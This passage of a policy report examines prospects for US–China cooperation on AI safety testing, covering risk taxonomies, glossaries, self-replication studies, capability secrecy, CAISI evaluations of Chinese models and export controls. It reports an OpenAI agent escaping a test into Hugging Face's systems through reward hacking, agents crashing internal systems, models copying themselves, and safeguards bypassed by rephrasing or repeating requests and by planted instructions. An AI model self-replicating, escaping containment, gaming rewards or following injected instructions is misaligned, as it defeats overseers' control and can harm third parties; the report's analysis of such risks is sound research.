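The Department of Commerce gave CAISI a much shorter list of risks in its June 2025 statement on the centre's new role. The department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also told CAISI to assess the abilities of American and adversaries' AI systems, and to look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in the adversaries' models.

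The table compares the subjects that each side tests or names.

| Subject | China's 2025 standard | China's Framework 2.0 | CAISI's 2025 priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Tested, with a pass mark | Named | Only as foreign influence in adversaries' models |
| Discrimination | Tested, with a pass mark | Named | Not named |
| Privacy and copyright | Tested, with a pass mark | Named | Not named |
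| Help with cyberattacks | No ability test | Named | Named |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | No ability test | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | No ability test | Named | Not named |

Almost all of the overlap is between a Chinese guidance document and an American list of priorities. China's detailed, numerical requirements cover subjects that CAISI was not asked to test.

Unlike Chinese companies, American companies do not have to pass a test of political content before releasing a chatbot to the public. A July 2025 executive order requires "ideological neutrality", but only in models the US government buys. CAISI does look at political answers from Chinese models, and in 2025 it scored some of these models on how often they repeated Communist Party narratives. An answer about Chinese history that helps a model pass the Chinese test could therefore count against it in a CAISI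 evaluation.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, stated the American objection in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*: "We are not going to help Beijing red-team their censorship systems." Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The concern is practical because the same methods can find a way around a ban on weapons advice or a ban on discussing a protest.

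Each government also treats the other's models as a possible threat. CAISI looks for backdoors in adversaries' systems. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Both governments are looking for the same kind of flaw, but neither has much reason to help the other find it.

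### Chinese tests for extreme risks

Chinese researchers have come much closer than Chinese regulators to the tests that American developers run. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. Evaluators who follow it produce something close to a threat model, describing where a model will be deployed, where the threat comes from and which abilities would make the harm possible.

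The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards. A red line marks a risk that the framework classifies as intolerable, and a developer whose model crosses it should suspend development or deployment. Models that have crossed neither line are in the green zone.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) applied this scheme to recent models in July 2025. It covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for deception and self-replication, though some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were yellow.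 Most models were yellow for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out yellow for biological and chemical risks.

Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results resembled his own company's. That is encouraging, but very different tests can produce similar findings, and nobody has published a comparison of the two sets of methods. The laboratory's red lines do not decide whether a company may launch a model in China, because the laboratory is not the regulator. However, it helped TC260 draft the 2024 requirements, so the people who write the official tests are at least familiar with its work.

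Shanghai AI Laboratory updated its results in February 2026 with version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which adds more complex cyber scenarios and tests of agents that expand their own memory and tools. The five areas it covers do not include biological or chemical risks, which are two of the three examples in CAISI's founding list. The latest Chinese results are therefore of limited use for the comparison that American officials would probably want most.

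Another Chinese group, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led the development of *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks published in February. In November, staff from two more Chinese groups, Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, released the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how developers should manage the risks of open-weight models. Because Z.AI builds such models, the framework has a better chance of affecting practice than one written by outside researchers alone.

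### Two glossaries for one conversation

American and Chinese experts have also worked directly on the language problem. Since October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a track two dialogue on AI and national security, meaning talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

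A speaker at a Brookings (2025) event recalled that the participants found early on that they had no shared definitions, so they could not tell exactly what the other side thought. They decided to write glossaries. Each team wrote its own definitions, although China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, has described the result as a shared glossary. Dong Ting, a Chinese participant, told the newspaper that the aim was both to agree and to understand "why we define things differently".

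Tsinghua CISS and Brookings published their first pair of glossaries in August 2024. Both *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (Tsinghua CISS, 2024) and *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (Brookings, 2024) deal mostly with military matters and begin with terms about weapons. The two teams turned to AI risk at a meeting in Munich in February 2025, where they proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

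The American and Chinese definitions of "loss of control" differ. For the American experts, it means that people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because the system deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese definition appeared in December 2025 in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*. Li Qiang, who wrote the glossary, found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI. Under the glossary's definition, control is lost if people cannot effectively oversee the system and intervene, or if the system fails to operate as people intended.

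The first alternative in the Chinese definition closely matches the American definition, but the second is much broader. Suppose an AI agent deletes the wrong files and an engineer stops it within a minute. This could count as a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the agent did not do what people wanted, but it would not under the American one, because the engineer was able to stop it.

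Li also quotes a passage from Framework 2.0 that applies the phrase "loss of control" to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. If a terrorist used a model to learn how to make a weapon, under the Chinese text this would count as a loss of control over dangerous knowledge. American testers would call it misuse and test how much the model helps a person, whereas they study loss of control by testing what a model can do on its own.

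The American definition of catastrophic risk in the Brookings glossary is the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The population threshold is nearly 70 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China. Many of the harms that governments test for, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, are far smaller. The Bletchley signatories warned of "catastrophic" harm without giving a number, and they probably did not have one this high in mind.

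The glossaries have made misunderstandings easier to spot, as intended, but they are less helpful to testers. The American glossary has no entry for "evaluation", "threshold" or "red teaming", and it describes its definitions as unofficial.

### Self-replication: one red line, different verdicts

Self-replication is a good test of how far two sides can get by agreeing on a harm. If a model could copy itself to other computers, switching off the first one might not stop it. Scientists from both countries named autonomous replication as a red line in their 2024 Beijing Statement, and both glossary teams' definitions refer to it or quote a text that does.

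In December 2024 Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to software that let it plan and run commands on a computer where its own files were available, then told it to replicate itself and gave it no further help. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of the system was running at the end.

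Qwen replicated itself in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. The Fudan researchers concluded that both had crossed the red line, although OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of risk for their own, more capable models. In a March 2025 follow-up, the group reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer.

The UK AI Security Institute looked at the same danger and reached a more cautious conclusion. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divided what a model would have to do to spread in the real world, against people who wanted to stop it, into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, stealing its own weights from the developer, installing itself on new computers, and staying there for a long time. It tested five frontier models on 20 families of tasks covering these parts.

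The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. On the hardest versions of the tasks, its rate was above 50% for nine families. Models could rent computers from cloud companies and steal lightly protected weights, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the models yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could emerge soon.

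The results differed because the two teams defined the ability differently. The Fudan team measured one part of the problem under favourable conditions, while the British team required models to complete the whole chain of steps. This is much harder. If a model had a 50% chance of completing each of four independent steps, its chance of completing all four would be 0.5^4, or about 6%. Scoring does not explain the difference, because the British method was the more generous one. Under it, both Fudan models would have scored 100%, since each succeeded at least once in ten trials.

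Pan and colleagues were right that the models could copy themselves, but their experiment did not establish the danger that "red line" suggests, because a copy on a machine that researchers control is easy to delete. However, part of the British test matters less for the models that the Fudan team used, because anyone can download the weights of Llama or Qwen and nobody needs to steal them. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the best American ones are mostly closed, so testers in the two countries could reasonably start with different assumptions about where the weights are.

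The disagreement also exists within China. Seven months after the Fudan paper, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for self-replication and found that no model crossed its red line. The two Shanghai groups were using "red line" for different thresholds. The official Chinese test includes neither threshold, even though Fudan University helped draft the 2025 standard and two names from the Fudan paper, Pan Xudong and Yang Min, appear among the standard's main drafters.

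Models have improved a great deal since these experiments. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though the institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. In 2026 an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Xiao writes that an open-weight model from China's Z.ai helped to contain the agent. The escape shows an agent getting past a barrier outside a purpose-built exercise, though this is different from self-replication. The cautious British verdict of early 2025 is not a reliable description of current models.

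To use each other's results on self-replication, the two countries would have to agree on where the model's weights are at the start, who pays for the new computers, what defences the model faces and how long a copy must survive. These questions are not especially political, and declarations leave out this kind of detail.

### Whether a few shared fears are enough

Many experts think the two governments could set aside most of their differences and test only for harms that neither wants, such as terrorists building a biological weapon or criminals shutting down a power grid. Singer recommends limiting talks to extreme risks, beginning with how to test for them. Xiao, deputy director of CISS, considers misuse by non-state groups the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Sheehan has made the same argument about cyberattacks, telling Axios that the two states may use malware against each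 other, but "they don't want random people on the street doing it".

This addresses the problem of political content quite well, because American testers could help measure a model's ability to write malware without asking it about the Communist Party. It also fits the recent evidence, since Framework 2.0, the Shanghai tests and CAISI's priorities all include some of the same extreme harms.

But the self-replication results show that naming a harm does not settle how to measure it. Chemical weapons raise a similar difficulty. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked think tank, tested for hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials were asking how much a model would add to what a person could already find online. These documents date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers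 saw the two approaches converging, but the official Chinese standard still tests for forbidden content.

The two approaches can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose a model is able to explain how to make a nerve agent but always refuses. It would pass a test for forbidden content, but a tester who removed its safeguards would find a dangerous ability. If the model is open-weight, the second result matters more, because a user can retrain it to stop refusing.

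The two governments also share fewer fears when the attacker is a state. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American policymakers worried about AI improving the cyber abilities of "countries of concern", which include China. A test of how much a model would help a skilled state hacker is therefore a poor candidate for cooperation, while one that assumes an amateur or a small criminal group is more promising. Evaluators would have to state this limit in the threat model.

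The two sides would still have to agree on who draws up the list of risks. Bessent wanted the 2026 talks to focus on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, while Chinese experts have suggested a wider range of subjects. Sun Chenghao of CISS, for example, includes deepfakes, unreliable answers and unemployment, according to Xiao and colleagues. A similar mismatch had already hampered the two governments' first official talks, in Geneva in 2024. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS treats the definitions as strategic tools. It argues that the American emphasis on existential risks from frontier models makes American companies essential partners in controlling those risks.

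That suspicion would make Beijing wary of a list of AI risks written by the United States, even if it agreed with most of the list. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging evaluation and red-teaming methods with the United States, but she says China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments that Washington had defined alone, according to the aisafetychina newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

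## Secrecy about what models can do

Even if the United States and China agreed on which dangers to test for, each would have reasons to hide its results. A serious evaluation reveals facts about the model, and often about the people who tested it.

### What an evaluation gives away

One of those facts is how far ahead a country is. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. A government that thinks this way will not want its rival to know exactly how large the lead is, or in which skills it is smallest. Yet Washington announces estimates quite freely. Trump has spoken of a year or more, and in May 2026 CAISI published a figure of about eight months for publicly released models. The gap between unreleased models is probably more sensitive.

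Tests also find weaknesses that attackers can use. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), reported a UK AISI finding that users could get past the cyber safeguards of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, simply by asking again. Anyone who read the newsletter could then try this themselves.

Testers may reveal their threat model as well. Suppose American officials want to know whether a model could help criminals shut down part of the power grid. A realistic test would copy the grid's control systems, including their defences and weak points. A Chinese colleague who helped run the test would learn a lot about attacking the real grid. Bucknall and colleagues raise the same problem about digital infrastructure in general.

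Testers can avoid this by inventing a target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a model has to attack in 32 steps. It exposes no real organisation, but it also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A high score is therefore weaker evidence of what the model could do to real targets. To learn more, testers would have to add the kind of detail that governments keep secret.

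In biology, the test questions can be hazardous. To test whether a model could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen, testers would want to ask about the steps where amateurs usually fail. A list of those questions, with correct answers for the graders, would be a guide to the hardest parts of producing one. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reflects this concern. CAISI kept both its cyber and its biology safeguard questions private, but it described the 30 cyber requests in some detail, including the kinds of attack they covered, and described the biology questions only as "sensitive".

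Elicitation methods are also sensitive, because they can improve a model in ordinary use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This raised scores on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. CAISI used a prompt published by the Chinese developer Z.ai when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model on mathematics, and scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt. A tester who found a prompt that raised a rival model's score on a hacking test would give the rival a small improvement by sharing it.

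Finally, a test loses much of its value if a model has seen the questions in training, and it is hard to tell how often this happens. On a public software test, CAISI gave the DeepSeek V4 Pro model 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 81%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, the scores were 44% and 78%. DeepSeek's larger drop may mean that it had seen the public questions in training, or that the private test is harder for weaker models. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, dropped about as much, from 73% to 41%, which fits the second explanation. CAISI could make this comparison only because it had kept one set of questions private, and it would lose that ability if it shared them with the Chinese government.

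### How researchers rate the risks of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues described four ways that working with a rival on AI safety could harm a country. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It could help the rival more than it helps the country. It could expose other secrets, such as how a power grid is defended. Or the rival could use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The researchers then rated four areas of work against these risks.

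| Area of work | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

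Verification means checking an existing claim about a model or a data centre. An evaluator might try to find out which data a developer used to train a model, whereas a verifier checks a claim that the developer used a particular data set. The difference matters between rivals because they can agree beforehand on what a check will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution.

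Testers evaluate a model for dangerous abilities because they don't know what it can do, so neither the US nor China can say in advance how sensitive the results will be.

Verification carries risks. An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also notice how the building is protected, and a rival that helps to design the checking software could include a way to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

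In this paper, protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for what a developer does when a model crosses a threshold. They have the lowest ratings because they mostly contain what both sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model to draft them. The researchers see the main drawback as political, since governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own industries.

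These ratings are judgements, and the researchers did not set out to weigh the benefits of each area. Secrecy can also make test results hard to compare. When American, British and Singaporean testers got different scores from one model in 2024, part of the gap came from how much work each team put into its prompts. A protocol that closed the gap would have to specify the prompts, but a government would want to hide prompts that test for a dangerous ability. A protocol vague enough to share safely may leave the scores as hard to compare as before.

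The researchers also point out that some evaluations are much less sensitive than others. They suggest testing how readily a model produces false or biased content, which requires no knowledge of weapons. This is a less suitable starting point for the United States and China than for most countries, because their governments disagree about political truth more than about almost anything else in AI, as their tests of chatbots show. The researchers' other suggestions suit the two countries better, such as research on how to detect that a model has seen the test questions in training.

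None of the sixteen ratings is higher than "moderate", and the researchers say that governments should not avoid cooperating on evaluations. The risk is concentrated in a few subjects, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which are also where American and Chinese fears overlap most.

### Who holds the secrets

Companies hold many of the secrets about what models can do. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do before any government does, and in the United States it largely controls who else finds out. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment included Mythos Preview, an American model from an Anthropic line that ASPI describes as too powerful to release to the general public. CAISI tested it with some of its safeguards off, and only the developer of a closed model can give testers such a version. A company also has commercial reasons to keep detailed results secret,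 because they show competitors what it will soon be selling.

Governments hold the rest. The Department of Commerce said in June 2025 that CAISI would lead unclassified evaluations, which leaves classified ones to other agencies. Outsiders cannot tell how many classified tests there are or what they have found. The two kinds of evaluation are not clearly separate either, since CAISI built some of its private tests with other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

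Officials can withhold a result without classifying it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 Just Security article by a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release in January 2025. The Commerce Department then kept the results internal for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

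In China, the state has more control over what companies may publish. Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and said the list included only flaws that were already public. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the company later took the list down and now sends new findings to state vulnerability databases. Security agencies also help shape Chinese tests. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, one vice-chair of a Chinese AI standards group comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

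An agreement between the two foreign ministries would therefore not be enough. American officials would need the consent of the companies that own the models and the agencies that own the tests. Chinese officials could perhaps instruct companies more easily, but they would still have to persuade their security services.

### Open weights and closed models

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a US congressional commission, found that most Chinese laboratories publish the weights of their models. The leading American models, by contrast, are closed. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, ranked third on one general index, behind two of Anthropic's closed Claude models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

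American testers can examine many of the best Chinese models without asking anyone. For its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on servers it controlled rather than through Z.ai's online service. Testing this way also keeps the questions secret, because they never reach the developer's computers.

To test a closed American model, a Chinese institute would have to send its questions to the American company, which could read them or might refuse it access. The company would also decide which safeguards were on, so the institute would be testing the product rather than the model's full abilities. American companies have become more wary of Chinese users since accusing Chinese developers of copying closed models by querying them.

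China can download some American models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, but they are a poor substitute for the closed ones. In late 2025, gpt-oss scored 42% on a test of exploiting known software flaws, compared with 66% for GPT-5, according to CAISI.

This asymmetry probably weakens the American interest in a deal. Washington can already download Chinese models whose weights are published, so Beijing has less to offer in exchange for access to American models. But published weights don't show how the developer tested the model or what its next model will be able to do. Even a short delay in releasing weights can limit outside testing. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights, and they could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

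The asymmetry could also shrink. Alibaba kept its Qwen-3.7 model closed but announced in July that Qwen-3.8 would be open. That month, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to CNAS (2026), an American think tank. If Beijing closed China's best models, American testers would need Chinese consent for the first time, and each side would control access that the other wanted.

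### What CAISI has found in Chinese models

Just Security counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The differences in security were larger. When CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests, phrased with a common trick for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. It was also, on average, 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in its work, for example by sending phishing emails from a simulated office.

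Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced these results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. In December it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from Moonshot, gave answers that agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, compared with 7% in English.

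Each of the five reports included a test of hacking skill.

| Report | Chinese model | Test | Its result | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench | 40% | 74% |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Cybench | 40% | 74% |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive | 32% | 71% |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21% | 57% |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 17 of 32 steps | 28.5 of 32 steps |

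CAISI moved to harder tests as models improved, so the rows do not show whether the gap is growing. To estimate that, CAISI (2026) used a method from the design of school exams in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

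A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by about ten. GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

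In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own technical report put it close to American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before it saw the results, so it cannot have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. But CAISI and DeepSeek each chose their own benchmarks. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also cited an independent index on which the gap between the two countries had stayed about the same, whereas CAISI's chart showed it widening.

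The two reports from July 2026 found smaller lags. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, and only about four months behind in cyber skills. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose.

Kimi K3, the subject of the latest report, was stronger still. It completed the whole attack on the simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The most reliable closed models succeeded six or seven times out of ten. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary, and their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability came from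 that one benchmark.

### Why one-sided testing is not shared practice

CAISI's reports have some features of parallel testing. CAISI uses many public benchmarks, publishes its settings, and has reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check for errors. A Chinese laboratory could rerun several of the tests on GLM-5.2 and compare the results.

But it could not do so for Mythos Preview, so it can check only one side of each comparison. It also cannot see CAISI's private questions, and no Chinese institute helped decide what the tests should measure. A Chinese regulator who reads that a model failed CAISI's biology safeguards test cannot find out what the model was asked, and so can make little use of the result.

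The intended use of the results is another obstacle. The Just Security article proposes that the US government turn such tests into standards and use the results to decide which Chinese models American firms may host. It also argues for more joint testing with allies, partly because Beijing would then find it harder to dismiss the restrictions as protectionism. This policy may be reasonable for the United States, but a Chinese developer that expects it has good reason to help American testers as little as possible.

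Beijing has voiced this fear about safety talks in general. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology, according to *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026). In July 2026 Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

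Other Chinese reactions have been more practical. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs the standards group mentioned above, called in March 2026 for exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Some companies have become more careful too. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and by October Moonshot had restricted Kimi's help with cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Both steps address weaknesses that CAISI's July reports described, though the companies may have taken them for unrelated reasons.

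### How much developers publish

A rival's tests would matter less if developers published good tests of their own. Concordia AI's July 2026 report, *State of AI Safety in China*, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the previous year, according to Thorbecke.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, got a much lower figure in October by counting models instead of companies. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%. Only nine models had results by launch day, The Indian Express reported in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

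The two counts are compatible. A company that publishes test results for one model and releases twenty others without them counts as a publisher for Concordia, but adds only one success in 21 for SemiAnalysis. The second figure also includes models from as far back as 2021, when hardly anyone expected such tests, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, which is more useful than either count for judging the prospects of shared evaluation.

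SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, so the size of the difference is unknown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents with some of their major releases, and these often cover dangerous abilities. But practice varies a lot within each country. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave Anthropic the best overall grade, partly for transparency. The panel gave failing grades to xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe.

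The previous edition found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no public safety framework. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, its reviewers also praised China's binding rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, which made Chinese firms more accountable than Western ones on some points. However, the rules require companies to report incidents only to the authorities, not to the public.

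Chinese institutes have partly filled the gap. Besides the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests, Concordia AI runs a public platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked think tank, published full security results for coding models for the first time in November 2025, according to AI Safety in China. For 2026, it invited companies to register their models for a round of safety tests and planned to publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. American officials may find more Chinese safety tests in the institutes' publications than in the developers'.

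### When disclosure helps the discloser

Governments sometimes gain by sharing information with a rival. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. They think a country could likewise share some AI safety techniques, such as a reliable way to stop a model from copying itself without permission.

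Disclosure can also reassure. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that if leaders can't see any of each other's safety work, they will assume the other side is neglecting it in a reckless race and will be tempted to do the same. Thorbecke draws on this argument to propose a modest aim for the official talks that would not require much trust, which is for each government to learn what the other fears and what it is doing in response.

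A country's claims about what its models cannot do reassure other countries only if they believe them. If China announced that its best model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, American officials would ask how hard the testers had tried, because a model can also score low when testers make little effort. To answer, the Chinese testers would have to describe their elicitation methods and perhaps their questions, which they would want to keep secret. Technical methods may eventually let them prove more about their results while revealing less about their tests.

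Information about accidents avoids much of this difficulty, because the other side can check it on its own systems. OpenAI traced its agent's escape into Hugging Face's systems largely to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. Colville found reports of the same problem in Chinese developers' technical papers, including cases where agents crashed internal systems, although none of the papers described an escape from a properly secured test. A Chinese developer that reads how the American agent escaped can check its own test environment for the same vulnerability, whether or not it believes OpenAI's other claims.

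## Export controls and national secrecy laws

A declaration does not change either country's laws. American researchers testing models with a Chinese institute would still have to obey US export controls, and their Chinese partners would have to obey China's rules on secrets, data and technology.

Suppose an evaluator at an American non-profit and an institute in Shanghai want to measure how well AI models can break into computer networks. On the American side, the main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The evaluator can break these rules without sending anything abroad, because BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exporting to include releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. This is called a deemed export, and it counts as an export to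 that person's country. Talking to someone or letting them inspect an item can be a release, according to BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*. The law therefore treats showing controlled code to a Chinese visitor in Boston much like sending it to Shanghai. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States are exempt, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*.

### Papers, test code and methods

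The evaluator can share published papers freely. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. This includes talks at open conferences and most code on public websites. The Shanghai institute can therefore use the Cybench hacking challenges or Inspect, the British testing program. The evaluator may also send an unpublished manuscript to a Chinese co-author if they intend to publish it.

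Private test code is harder to share. The evaluator could take it outside the regulations by posting it online, but the tests that most need to stay private can't be shared this way.

Whether an unpublished method needs an export licence depends on its subject. A better way of counting attempts is probably not on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of sensitive items, and could go to most Chinese institutes without a licence. But the list includes some software for breaking into computers and technology for producing dangerous pathogens, so tests of the harms that both governments fear most are the most likely to need a licence. Secrecy law is even stricter about nuclear weapons, because American law treats information about their design as classified from the moment it exists.

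An exemption for work on technical standards could help with a shared testing method. BIS revised its rules on this work in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024). Companies had worried that they might break the law by discussing unpublished ideas at meetings that blacklisted Chinese firms also attended. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* explains that such discussions are now exempt if the participants intend to publish the resulting standard and the technology is not in one of the more sensitive categories. BIS defines a standard broadly, as a document that sets out rules or guidelines "for common and repeated use", and does not require a particular kind of organisation to host the work.

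A protocol for testing AI models could plausibly qualify, although a cautious lawyer would ask BIS to confirm this. Singer, who supports talks on testing, would allow roughly the same exchange. He thinks the two sides can discuss how to organise red teams but should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or the specialist knowledge, in fields such as biology, that they feed into models.

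### Chinese institutes on the Entity List

The evaluator also has to check who the partner is. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), the Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans may not send controlled items without a licence, and the bureau generally presumes it will refuse one. For listed organisations, the requirement usually covers ordinary technology that other Chinese institutes could receive without a licence.

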